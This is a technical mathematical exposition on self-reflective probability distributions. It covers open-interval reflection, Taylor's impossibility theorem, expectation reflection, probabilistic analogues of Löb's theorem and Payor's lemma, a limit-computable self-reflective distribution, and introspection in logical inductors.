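An agent must choose between action B, which pays 5, and action A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, where G is now the liar with threshold 0.1. Since ℙ(G) = 0.1, the expected payoff of A is 9 if the choice does not affect G. If the agent instead calculates the expected payoff using the probability of G conditional on its taking A, it uses the ratio P('G and A') / P('A'). A reflective distribution can be certain that P('A') is positive and that this ratio is above one half. The agent then expects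 less than 5 from A and chooses B, as it was certain it would (ℙ(A) = 0).

In this example P('A') and P('G and A') are both infinitesimal, while the actual probabilities are both 0. These errors are too small to detect with any open interval. But the ratio of two infinitesimals can be any number, so the agent gets a large error when it divides them. This couldn't happen if ℙ(A) were positive, because the ratio would then be infinitely close to the correct conditional probability. However, agents that compare their options in this way need conditional probabilities for the actions they are certain not to take.

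Fallenstein had met similar problems and tentatively concluded that open-interval reflection is too weak for agents of this type. Strengthening it is difficult. Since P('A') is infinitesimal, if the agent's beliefs conditional on A also had to satisfy the interval statements, they would include near-certainty that it chooses B, which is a strange belief to hold while supposing that it chooses A.

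## Why the distribution cannot be certain of its own reflection principle

Open-interval reflection is the rule that whenever a sentence's probability lies between two bounds, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Every coherent distribution that obeys this rule is certain of infinitely many separate facts about itself, such as that P('φ') is between 0.59 and 0.61, but assigns probability 0 to the rule itself.

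### The rule as a sentence

Open-interval reflection is a condition on ℙ that we state from outside the language, so another name for it is outer reflection. Replacing ℙ with P throughout turns it into a sentence of the language:

for all φ, a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

This sentence, R, expresses inner reflection. A first-order language can't quantify over sentences, so "for all φ" in R means "for every whole number that codes a sentence". The code of the interval statement is computable in arithmetic from the code of φ and the two bounds.

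R goes beyond the interval statements in two ways. First, if the distribution is certain of an interval statement ψ, outer reflection only guarantees that P('ψ') is above 0.999, 0.999999 and so on, whereas R requires it to be exactly 1. Second, R applies to whatever value P('φ') has in each world, and this value can lie inside an interval when ℙ(φ) is only at its edge, as with the liar sentences.

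*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* discusses self-modifying programs. Such a program would have a use for R, because it can't check infinitely many interval statements one at a time before relying on a successor.

### The contradiction

Take the liar with threshold 1, and add a lower bound so that it has the form of an interval statement:

G ↔ B, where B is the sentence −1 < P('G') < 1.

Suppose that a coherent ℙ satisfies outer reflection and is certain of R. Now consider any world in which R is true.

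1. If B were true in this world, R with the bounds −1 and 1 would give P('B') = 1.
2. T proves that G and B are equivalent, so P('G') = 1 as well.
3. But B implies that P('G') is below 1. So B is false in this world, and so is G.

Since the distribution is certain of R, it gives G probability 0. But 0 lies between −1 and 1, so outer reflection makes the distribution certain of B, and therefore of G. No coherent distribution can give G both probability 0 and probability 1.

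Step 2 also assumes that P gives provably equivalent sentences the same value. Coherence guarantees this for ℙ but not for P. So the argument shows that the distribution can't be certain of both R and P('G') = P('B').

According to the *Walkthrough*, the draft already stated that a contradiction follows if ℙ is certain of the general principle. The draft left open whether some weaker principle could capture the interesting behaviour of reflection and be both true of ℙ and certain according to ℙ.

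### Taylor's theorem

The distribution can't give even a 1% probability to R and its own coherence both holding. Let K be the sentence "P is coherent, and R is true". Jessica Taylor proved that no coherent distribution that satisfies outer reflection gives K a positive probability.

The liar G is enough to prove it. Suppose ℙ(K) = k, with k greater than 0.

1. In every world where K is true, P is coherent and so gives equivalent sentences the same value. By the argument above, G is false in that world.
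2. These worlds have total weight k, so ℙ(G) is at most 1 − k, which is less than 1.
3. By outer reflection, the distribution is certain of B, and so ℙ(G) = 1. This contradicts step 2.

If k is 0.01, for example, G is false in worlds with a total weight of at least 0.01, so ℙ(G) is at most 0.99. The distribution must then be certain that P('G') is below 0.995, and therefore certain of G, which contradicts the bound of 0.99. The same contradiction follows if k is one in a billion, because any doubt about G puts ℙ(G) below 1, which makes G certain.

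Liars with lower thresholds give a slightly stronger result, without any assumption about the coherence of P. For a rational p strictly between 0 and 1, let

Gₚ ↔ Bₚ, where Bₚ is the sentence −1 < P('Gₚ') < p.

By outer reflection, ℙ(Gₚ) = p, so ℙ(Bₚ) = p too. Since p is less than 1, the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('Bₚ') being below 1. But R requires P('Bₚ') to be 1 in every world where Bₚ is true. So R fails in worlds with a total weight of at least p, which means ℙ(R) is at most 1 − p. For example, the liar with threshold 0.99 limits ℙ(R) to 0.01. Since p can be as close to 1 as we like, ℙ(R) = 0.

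The distribution is therefore certain that R is false. But R is true when P means ℙ, because R then states outer reflection, which ℙ satisfies. The threshold-1 liar produces the same kind of false certainty.

A distribution can satisfy inner reflection without satisfying outer reflection. Taylor mentions this without proof, but an example is easy to build. Let ℚ be a coherent distribution that respects Peano arithmetic and satisfies outer reflection. Take the ordinary whole numbers, let P have the values of ℚ, and let ℙ give the resulting world weight 1. Then ℙ is certain that P is coherent and that R is true. The values it assigns to P are correct for ℚ but badly wrong for ℙ itself. Since ℚ(G) = 1, ℙ is certain that P('G') = 1 and therefore that G is false, so ℙ(G) = 0.

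### Gaining self-trust by conditioning

Taylor's theorem came out of an attempt, with Christiano and Fallenstein, to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles and, through them, about itself. They hoped the system would indirectly give its own reflection principle a nonzero probability, so that it could gain more reflective power by conditioning on that principle, and then repeat the process.

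Conditioning on K replaces each probability ℙ(φ) with

ℙ(φ and K) / ℙ(K).

The new distribution is certain of K. If it also gave a positive probability to the corresponding statement about itself, one could condition on that statement, and so on. Logicians similarly strengthen Peano arithmetic by adding the axiom that it is consistent, then the axiom that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on.

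Because ℙ(K) is 0, the formula becomes 0/0. Conditioning on evidence doesn't change this. If K has probability 0, so does "E and K" for every sentence E, so K still has probability 0 after the distribution conditions on any E of positive probability. One could instead use the inner ratio P('φ and K') / P('K') in worlds where P('K') is a positive infinitesimal, but outer reflection doesn't constrain ratios of infinitesimals, which is why the agent chose the worse of two payoffs in the previous section's example.

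### Allowing a margin of error

A commenter on Taylor's result asked whether inner reflection would survive with some tolerance ε:

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') = 1.

The commenter had come to this idea while looking for a way around a related paradox, in which a system trusts that someone will eventually press a button. Fallenstein replied that the principle holds if the "= 1" at the end also becomes "> 1 − ε". More exactly, for every sentence φ, all rational a and b, and every rational ε above 0, an outer-reflective ℙ is certain that

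if a < P('φ') < b, then P('ψ') > 1 − ε,

where ψ is the sentence a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε. The proof applies outer reflection twice.

1. Suppose the distribution isn't certain of this conditional. Then there is a positive probability that P('φ') lies between a and b while P('ψ') is at most 1 − ε.
2. In particular, a < P('φ') < b has positive probability. By the closed converse of outer reflection, a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.
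3. So ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε, and outer reflection gives ℙ(ψ) = 1.
4. Since 1 is greater than 1 − ε, outer reflection also makes the distribution certain that P('ψ') > 1 − ε. This contradicts step 1.

The 0.3 liar shows why the interval has to widen. Without the wider bounds, and with ε = 0.01, one instance would be "if P('G') is below 0.3, then P gives that fact a probability above 0.99". This fails in the 30% of worlds where P('G') is below 0.3, because P gives that fact a probability of about 0.3 there. With the wider bounds, P only has to give a probability above 0.99 to P('G') being below 0.31, and it does. Lowering the required probability from 1 to 1 − ε instead allows P('ψ') to fall short of 1 by an infinitesimal, which outer reflection can't rule out.

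Fallenstein's derivation covers one choice of φ, a and b at a time, so it doesn't follow that the distribution is certain of the single sentence that covers all choices. By countable additivity, the worlds in which every instance holds have weight 1. But these worlds contain infinitely large whole numbers, some of which count as codes of "sentences" there. The general sentence applies to these codes too, while none of the instances does. It could therefore be false in every world even though the distribution is certain of each instance.

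Fallenstein recalled that Christiano had a proof that the general version is impossible when ε is small enough, but didn't remember the details. Christiano then sketched the idea without proving it. He thought one could construct a suitable liar from a Lipschitz function that has no approximate fixed point. A Lipschitz function has a limit on how steeply it can change, so its graph has no jumps, unlike the ordinary liar's. An approximate fixed point is an input that the function moves by less than some small distance. Every continuous function from a finite-dimensional cube to itself has an exact fixed point, by Brouwer's theorem. But in infinitely many dimensions, some Lipschitz functions move every input by at least a fixed distance, measured by the coordinate that moves most. That is the relevant measure when a single ε has to work for every sentence. If self-referential sentences could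 express such a function, their probabilities would miss their required values by more than a small ε allows.

Christiano wanted someone to check the argument more carefully and look for loopholes. He also thought it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle than the one under discussion. Someone then suggested letting ε depend on φ, which might avoid the problem, but the reply was that there was no obvious rule for choosing ε.

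### Reflection for averages

Christiano had also asked whether any reflection principle of this general kind could be both true of a distribution and certain according to it. A proof from December 2015 shows that one can, if the principle concerns expected values instead of intervals. (Sam Eisenstat had found a significant gap in an earlier version of the argument.)

Let X be a quantity that the theory can define and can prove to lie within some fixed bounds. Its expected value, 𝔼(X), is its average over all worlds according to their weights. Add a symbol E to the language as a name for 𝔼. Expectation reflection requires that

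𝔼(E('X')) = 𝔼(X).

This condition requires the distribution's average estimate of its own expected value for X to be correct. If X is 1 when a sentence φ is true and 0 when φ is false, then the expected value of X is the probability of φ, so the condition becomes 𝔼(P('φ')) = ℙ(φ).

Outer reflection implies this condition on probabilities, because it puts P('φ') within an infinitesimal of ℙ(φ) in almost every world. The converse fails, since overestimates and underestimates can now cancel. For the 0.3 liar, the weights could be as follows:

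| Weight | P('G') | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | true |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | false |

Here ℙ(G) = 0.4, and the average of P('G') is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, as required. These numbers need no infinitesimals. But the distribution knows much less about itself than before, because P('G') is either 0.25 or 0.5 in every world, never the correct 0.4. For G alone, the condition allows any probability from about 0.23 to 0.59, whereas outer reflection allows only 0.3.

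The threshold-1 liar G no longer causes a contradiction when the distribution is certain of its own reflection principle. In a world where P('G') is 0.75, the inner version of expectation reflection requires the average estimate of P('G') to be 0.75, but it doesn't require P to be certain that P('G') is below 1, which was the step that made G refute itself.

Any mixture of expectation-reflective distributions is also expectation-reflective, because the condition is a linear equation. For example, the earlier mixture that gave a truthteller S probability 1/2 was not outer-reflective, but its average estimate of P('S') is also 1/2, so it is still expectation-reflective for S.

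The proof depends on this. As in the draft, it uses Kakutani's theorem, which needs a rule that assigns each candidate F a non-empty set of permitted responses. The rule can't require a response to be certain both that E behaves like F and that E is reflective, because no response can satisfy both demands if F isn't reflective. For open intervals, a response that describes a non-reflective F accurately must assign probability 0 to E being reflective, but for averages, it can describe F correctly on average while giving most of its weight to worlds where E is reflective.

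Let d be the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from F to the nearest reflective candidate, H. The rule permits a response if its average estimates of E match F and it gives probability at least 1 − d to E being reflective. One such response gives weight 1 − d to worlds where E behaves like H, and weight d to worlds where E's values bring the averages back to those of F. Suppose F gives some quantity the expected value 0.6, H gives it 0.5, and d is 0.25. In the second group of worlds, E must then have the value 0.9, because 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6.

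If d were 0.05, the correcting value would be 2.5, which is impossible for the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1. The base theory must therefore allow E to take values far outside the proper bounds. This causes no problem at the fixed point, where F is one of its own permitted responses. F's average estimates of itself are then correct, so F is reflective and d is 0. The correcting worlds therefore have no weight, and the rule gives probability 1 to E being reflective. The same method can make the distribution certain of anything that holds for all reflective expectations, including that E respects the proper bounds and adds up correctly.

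The theorem's scope is less clear for complicated quantities. If a quantity's definition fails when E has improper values, the base theory may be unable to prove that the quantity has any bounds, and then the theorem doesn't cover it.

Logical inductors have a similar property. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence on a given day is approximately the value it expects, that same day, for that probability. This is one step in a proof that a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. Let q be the probability that it will give φ on some later day. Trust cannot be expressed by the obvious rule that, conditional on q being above p, today's probability for φ should be at least p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls this version "false and undesirable". The rule fails when φ is a liar sentence that is true exactly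 when q is below p, because φ is then false whenever q is above p. A liar sentence also refuted the similar rule of deference in Campbell-Moore's proof.

The theorem replaces the sharp test of whether q is above p with a ramp, a quantity that rises steadily from 0 at q = p to 1 at q = p + δ. Today's expected value for the ramp, counting only cases where φ is true, must be at least about p times its expected value over all cases. For the liar, the ramp is 0 whenever φ is true, so its expected value over all cases must be close to 0. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, a later probability of 0.80001 gives a ramp value of 0.001, while the sharp test would give 1.

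## Why Löb's argument does not bring the contradiction back

The closed converse implies that if a distribution satisfying open-interval reflection gives any positive probability to the claim that P('φ') is at least 0.9, the claim is correct. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent theory of arithmetic can prove that its own proofs are reliable in this way. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that Löb's proof does not yield a new contradiction when "is provable" is replaced by "has high probability", although the similarity might suggest one. Some step of the adapted proof must therefore fail.

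### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence which states that T proves A. Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □θ → θ, then T proves θ.

Henkin's sentences meet this condition, so they are all provable. If θ is a contradiction, □θ → θ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

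The proof needs three facts about provability, for all sentences A and B:

1. Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and T can check it.
2. Modus ponens: T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of B.
3. Introspection: T proves □A → □□A. There is a recipe, which T can describe, for turning a proof of A into a proof that A is provable.

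The idea behind the proof is a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The philosopher Graham Priest shows in *Inference* (2021) that Löb's proof has the same structure, with provability in place of truth.

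Suppose that T proves □θ → θ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence C for which T proves C ↔ (□C → θ).

1. T proves C → (□C → θ). By necessitation and modus ponens, it also proves □C → (□□C → □θ).
2. By introspection T proves □C → □□C, so it proves □C → □θ.
3. By the supposition about θ, T proves □C → θ.
4. That sentence is equivalent to C, so T proves C.
5. By necessitation T proves □C, and with step 3 it proves θ.

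Löb's theorem does not depend on what □ means. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that it also holds if □ stands for knowledge, provided that knowledge meets the theorem's conditions.

### The conditions for probability

Maurmann found analogues of all three conditions for a distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection. For necessitation, coherence gives every theorem probability 1. For introspection, if ℙ(A) > a, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the sentence P('A') > a. Modus ponens holds with some loss of probability. For example, if A → B has probability above 0.99 and A has probability above 0.98, then B has probability above 0.97.

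The closed converse, which holds for every sentence, replaces the supposition in Löb's proof that □θ implies θ. So if the rest of the proof carried over, every sentence would have probability 1, including 0 = 1.

Maurmann had hoped for a more modest theorem that would settle the probabilistic truthtellers, which can have any of three probabilities under open-interval reflection. In arithmetic, Löb's theorem similarly settles every sentence that asserts its own provability.

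### The sentence L

Fix any sentence θ, and let L be a sentence with

L ↔ (if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1).

Maurmann's version of the argument goes as follows.

1. By coherence, the distribution is certain that if L is true and P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1.
2. Suppose ℙ(L) > 0. By open-interval reflection, the distribution is certain that P('L') > 0.
3. The worlds that contain L have positive weight, and P('L') > 0 in almost all of them. So P('θ') = 1 has positive probability.
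4. By the closed converse, ℙ(θ) = 1.

This proves that if ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1. L is the same statement with P in place of ℙ, so L appears to be proved. The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude that L is certain, and θ would follow.

But steps 1 to 4 are our reasoning about ℙ. They show that the condition holds of ℙ, but ℙ may still assign it a probability below 1, or even 0. Open-interval reflection guarantees probability 1 only for open conditions, meaning conditions that still hold after any small enough change in the probabilities. The guarantee does not cover the condition in L, which is closed and holds only when P('L') = 0 or P('θ') = 1.

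Suppose, for example, that ℙ(θ) = 0.2. Then ℙ(L) must be 0, because step 4 rules out anything higher. The distribution assigns probability 1 to P('θ') being between 0.199 and 0.201, and to P('L') being below 0.001 or any other positive number we choose. This still allows P('L') to be a tiny positive number, in which case the condition fails.

In general, if ℙ(θ) < 1, then ℙ(L) = 0, even though the condition L states is true of ℙ. The distribution therefore assigns probability 1 to the negation of L, and so to both the correct claim that P('θ') isn't 1 and the false claim that P('L') is positive. The same error occurs with a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own probability is at most 0.

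The reverse doesn't hold, since ℙ(L) can be 0 even when ℙ(θ) = 1. Let θ be the liar sentence with threshold 1. Then ℙ(θ) = 1, but the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('θ') < 1, so ℙ(L) = 0 by step 3.

### Rewording the sentence

One might try to give L some slack:

L ↔ (if P('L') > 0.01, then P('θ') ≥ 0.99).

With ℙ(θ) = 0.2, this is equivalent in almost every world to P('L') ≤ 0.01, which makes it a mirror sentence with threshold 0.01, so ℙ(L) = 0.01. The condition is again true of ℙ, but it is still closed, and L now has a small positive probability instead of probability 0.

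To make the whole condition open, we have to change both inequalities:

L ↔ (if P('L') ≥ 0.01, then P('θ') > 0.99).

Step 2 now fails because it requires the distribution to assign probability 1 to P('L') ≥ 0.01 whenever ℙ(L) ≥ 0.01. Open-interval reflection doesn't guarantee this when ℙ(L) is exactly 0.01, which it is here, because with ℙ(θ) = 0.2, L behaves like the ordinary liar with threshold 0.01.

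Maurmann explains why no choice of inequalities works. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the negation of an open condition is closed. The "if" part therefore has to be closed for the conditional to be open, but step 2 requires it to be open. Löb's original proof avoids this conflict because provability has no degrees and introspection applies to every provable sentence.

### Armstrong's margin

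Replacing "at least 0.95" with "above 0.949" loses very little precision, so it may be surprising that the argument can't absorb the loss. Stuart Armstrong's *Probabilistic Löb theorem* shows where the loss matters. He considers this analogue of Löb's theorem, for any threshold above 0:

if the distribution is certain that "if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q", then it is certain of Q.

For modus ponens to hold inside the language, a reflective distribution should assign probability 1 to the statement that P obeys the probability rules, so we assume it does. Armstrong's introspection condition includes a small margin. For example, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that if P('A') is at least 0.951, then P assigns probability at least 0.999 to P('A') being at least 0.95. The margin, here 0.001, can be as small as we like but not zero.

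Suppose the distribution is certain that if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q. Let M be a sentence with

M ↔ (if P('M') ≥ 0.95, then Q).

1. Consider the worlds in which P('M') ≥ 0.951. By introspection, P gives the statement P('M') ≥ 0.95 a probability of at least 0.999 in almost all of them.
2. M and that statement together imply Q. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.049 + 0.001, so P('Q') ≥ 0.95.
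3. Since 0.95 is more than 0.9, Q is true by the supposition.

So the distribution is certain that if P('M') ≥ 0.951, then Q. To conclude that M is certain, we would need the same result for P('M') ≥ 0.95. The proof doesn't cover worlds where P('M') is at least 0.95 but below 0.951. A smaller margin narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If the margin were zero, M would be certain, so the distribution would be certain that P('M') ≥ 0.95, and Q would follow.

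A commenter under Armstrong's post asked whether the margin had any justification besides preventing Löb's theorem. The liar sentence also justifies it, for the same reason that inner reflection needs wider bounds. If Q is 0 = 1, then M is the liar sentence with threshold 0.95. In the 5% of worlds where M is false, P('M') is at least 0.95, but P assigns that statement a probability of only about 0.05, so introspection without a margin fails there.

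### A counterexample

The same commenter asked whether another proof might succeed where this one fails. Armstrong's counterexample shows that the probabilistic version of the theorem is false, so no proof of it can succeed.

Let F be the contradiction 0 = 1. Since ℙ(F) = 0, open-interval reflection makes the distribution certain that P('F') is below 0.1. It is therefore certain that "P('F') ≥ 0.9" is false. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the distribution is certain that

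if P('F') ≥ 0.9, then F.

The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then make F certain. But F has probability 0.

Armstrong reaches the same conditional from weaker assumptions. He only needs the distribution to be certain that P('not F') is close to 1 and that P('F') and P('not F') add up to 1. Together, these imply that P('F') is close to 0. Arithmetic has no counterpart to the second assumption. T proves "not F" and proves that "not F" is provable, but it can't conclude that F is unprovable, because an inconsistent theory proves both.

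So no coherent distribution can satisfy the introspection condition without a margin and also assign probability 1 to the claim that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1. By Armstrong's proof, a distribution that did both would assign probability 1 to F.

Armstrong thought one version of the argument might survive, in which the distribution is certain that "if P('A') > 0, then A". This didn't trouble him, since P('A') > 0 is almost always true if P only approximates the real probabilities. But this version also fails for a distribution that is certain of its own coherence. Coherence requires any contradiction F to have probability exactly 0, so the distribution is certain that P('F') > 0 is false. It is therefore certain that "if P('F') > 0, then F", but F still has probability 0.

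In *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, Demski gives an intuitive reason to expect the theorem to fail. He reads Löb's theorem as equating trust with belief, because a theory can prove that its proofs of x are reliable only if it proves x. But someone who reasons with probabilities can think their estimate for x is very accurate even when that estimate is very low. The distribution's attitude to F is an extreme case of this.

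### A lemma that survives

The failure of Löb's theorem removes an obstacle to self-trust, but it also rules out a useful argument for cooperation. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that both will. Let x be "both cooperate". Then □x → x is provable, so by Löb's theorem x is provable, and they cooperate. This reasoning no longer works if the programs rely on high probability instead of proof.

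Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* offers a replacement. Choose a threshold c strictly between 0 and 1, let B(x) be the sentence P('x') > c, and let R be the sentence B(x) → x. The lemma is that

if B(R) → x is certain, then x is certain.

Löb's proof needs the full modus ponens condition, which fails for a fixed threshold. If A and A → B each have probability above 0.9, it follows only that B has probability above 0.8. Demski's proof needs only the rule that a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that logically implies it.

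*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that the lemma holds in the draft's logic, but it treats certainty and provability as interchangeable. Demski objected that the liar with threshold 1 has probability 1 and is neither true nor provable. The lemma can do without that assumption if the distribution satisfies open-interval reflection and is certain of its own coherence:

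1. x logically implies R, so the distribution is certain that if B(x), then B(R).
2. By the lemma's premise, B(R) → x is certain. So B(x) → x is certain, and this is R.
3. Since ℙ(R) = 1, which is above c, open-interval reflection makes B(R) certain.
4. By the premise again, x is certain.

Step 3 requires only that when a statement has probability 1, the distribution also gives probability 1 to the claim that the statement's probability is above c. Being above c is an open condition, so the mismatch that stops Löb's proof doesn't arise. The lemma still doesn't make contradictions certain. If x is F, then R is certain, as in Armstrong's counterexample, and so is B(R). The implication B(R) → F therefore has probability 0, and the lemma's premise fails.

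## Whether such a distribution can be defined or computed

The fixed-point theorem proves that some coherent distribution satisfies open-interval reflection, but it doesn't identify one. P is also just a symbol that nothing in T connects to a calculation, so "P('φ') < 0.3" is about the distribution only because mathematicians outside the system read it that way. Christiano asked whether a distribution could instead be reflective about its own definition. Instead of adding the symbol P to the language, one would write a formula that defines a number D('φ') for every sentence φ, and these numbers would be the probabilities in ℙ. Whenever a < ℙ(φ) < b, ℙ would assign probability 1 to a < D('φ') < b. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat constructed such a distribution in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

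### A definition that its own theory cannot predict

The natural plan is to repeat the fixed-point proof with D in place of P. The permitted responses to a candidate ℙ are the coherent distributions that assign probability 1, for every margin of error, to the statement that D agrees with ℙ within that margin. A fixed point is a ℙ that itself assigns probability 1 to these statements, and D can make them true by outputting the values of ℙ.

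Kakutani's theorem requires every candidate to have at least one permitted response, including candidates that are badly wrong about their own values. P met this requirement easily because it is a bare symbol, and T proves nothing about its values. But D has a definition, so T can prove facts about its values. Let G be the liar sentence G ↔ D('G') < 0.3, and suppose T proves that D('G') is below 0.4. A candidate with ℙ(G) = 0.9 then has no permitted response, and the theorem no longer applies, because a response would have to assign probability 1 both to D('G') being above 0.8 and to its being below 0.4.

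A simple definition of D, such as one that outputs the first fixed point in some ordering, could easily run into this problem. If T could prove that a fixed point exists, it could also prove that D is coherent and reflective. Every distribution that respects T would then assign probability 1 to this statement, and by Taylor's theorem none of them could be reflective.

Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat therefore define D in two steps, and the first keeps T from proving anything about D's values that would cause trouble:

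1. Search for a proof in T that D violates some finite list of bounds, such as "D('φ₁') is between 0.2 and 0.3, and D('φ₅') is between 0.8 and 0.9". If the search finds one, output values that satisfy the list, and output 0 for every other sentence.
2. If there is no such proof, output the values of a fixed point.

The definition mentions D itself, which the diagonal lemma allows.

In step 1, D does what T has proved it won't do. Suppose T proved that D violates some finite list of bounds. The search would find a first such proof after finitely many steps, and T can check a finite search. So T would also prove that D satisfies the list, and T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't rule out any finite list of bounds on D. By the compactness theorem, T is consistent with all the interval statements of any candidate at once, so every candidate has a permitted response and a fixed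 point exists.

If T is consistent, the search in step 1 never succeeds, and all of D's values come from step 2. Step 1 matters only because of what D would do if the search succeeded. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat compare it to the "chicken step" in some formal models of decision-making, where an agent takes an action as soon as it finds a proof that it won't.

### Calculating the values with a halting oracle

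In the first version of the construction, step 2 outputs the fixed point that gives the lowest probabilities to the earliest sentences on a list. This defines a distribution, but the definition needs set theory because it compares all the fixed points, each of which is an infinite list of numbers.

The second version replaces the comparison with a calculation. It uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary program can do this.

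The calculation starts from axioms about a new symbol, P. Under these axioms, P is coherent, respects T, and assigns probability 1 to D agreeing with it to within any margin of error. The axioms are consistent because a fixed point satisfies them, and the proof that a fixed point exists holds whatever D does in step 2. The program then goes through a list of all sentences and keeps each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept. It checks this by using the oracle to determine whether a search for a contradiction would ever stop. The sentences it keeps form a world, and D('φ') is the real number infinitely close to the value of P('φ') in that world.

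If P('φ') is a positive infinitesimal, the world contains the statement 0 < P('φ') < 1/n for every n, but no ordinary number lies in all of these intervals. The program therefore slightly widens the interval it finds before reporting it, so that the interval includes 0, the number P('φ') rounds to.

An ordinary program can approximate this calculation by treating any program that is still running as one that will never stop, and correcting its results whenever one stops. For each sentence and each degree of precision, the estimate changes only finitely many times and ends up correct, but the program can't detect when the last change has happened. Values that a program can approximate in this way are called limit-computable.

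### What the construction costs

Because of step 1, T can prove very little about D, not even that D is coherent. No distribution is coherent over an inconsistent theory, so if T could prove that D is coherent, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat acknowledge that this weakens the main reason for wanting a definable distribution, which was to let an agent use its theory to reason concretely about its own beliefs.

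They prove that if T is consistent, then D is coherent and reflective. If T is strong enough to prove this conditional, as they think Peano arithmetic probably is, then ℙ can't assign "T is consistent" a higher probability than it assigns "D is coherent and reflective". By Taylor's theorem the second probability is 0. So ℙ assigns probability 1 to T being inconsistent, although it also assigns probability 1 to every axiom of T.

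A reflective distribution could give the consistency of Peano arithmetic any probability when P was a bare symbol, but with D the probability has to be 0. In almost every world, an infinitely large number encodes a "proof" that D violates some list of bounds, and D takes its values from step 1. The list in such a world must be infinitely long, because ℙ is still right about D's value for every ordinary sentence to within any margin.

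According to a reply under the post, it doesn't matter much whether T proves useful facts about the distribution, as long as the distribution has no dogmatic false beliefs about itself, because one can then condition it on observations of its own behaviour. But this distribution gives probability 1 to the false claim that D is not both coherent and reflective, and conditioning on evidence of positive probability can't change that. The next step, according to the same reply, is to find a distribution that gives its own reflection principle a positive probability, which would require a weaker principle.

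### Why no program can do without the oracle

A distribution is computable if some program, given a sentence φ and a margin of error, always stops and returns an interval that contains ℙ(φ) and is narrower than the margin. No computable distribution is coherent over Peano arithmetic, or over any consistent theory that extends it, even if it contains no information about its own probabilities.

Suppose there were such a program. For any sentence φ, it could compute an interval around ℙ(φ) narrower than 1/2, which can't contain both 0 and 1. Let S be the procedure that outputs "yes" if the interval excludes 0 and "no" otherwise. If T proves φ, then ℙ(φ) = 1 and S outputs "yes". If T refutes φ, then ℙ(φ) = 0 and S outputs "no". For other sentences S may output either, but it always outputs one of them.

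The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence N that is equivalent to "S answers 'no' when given N".

- If S answers "no", T can prove this by working through the calculation. So T proves N, and S should have answered "yes".
- If S answers "yes", T can prove that too. So T refutes N, and S should have answered "no".

Either way there is a contradiction, so S can't exist. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat conclude that limit-computability is roughly the best one can hope for.

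### Logical inductors

A logical inductor is computable because its probabilities have to be coherent only in the limit, not on any particular day. On day n it assigns each sentence φ a probability ℙₙ(φ), which is also the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. As the days pass, another program gradually lists the theorems of T.

Traders are programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses don't, where a gain or loss is possible if the theorems listed so far don't rule it out. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on every new share from the day the proof appeared.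 *Logical Induction* defines a logical inductor as a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

The price of each sentence settles toward a limit, since a trader could profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. These limits form a distribution, ℙ∞, that is coherent over T, so the argument about S implies that no program can compute it. Therefore, no program can calculate, for every sentence, how many days the price will take to come within 0.01 of its limit.

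### Self-knowledge with margins

Each day's prices are computable, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. For a single sentence on a single day, nothing guarantees that the inductor has accurate beliefs about its own price, because it may not yet have learned how the two are related. The guarantee is for sequences. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences and let aₙ and bₙ be bounds, all of which an efficient program can write down. Let δₙ be positive margins that shrink to 0, also efficiently computable. Then there are positive errors εₙ that shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

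1. if aₙ + δₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, the inductor gives "aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ;
2. if ℙₙ(φₙ) is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, the inductor gives that statement a probability below εₙ.

The full paper calls this theorem "Introspection", and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls it "Self-knowledge".

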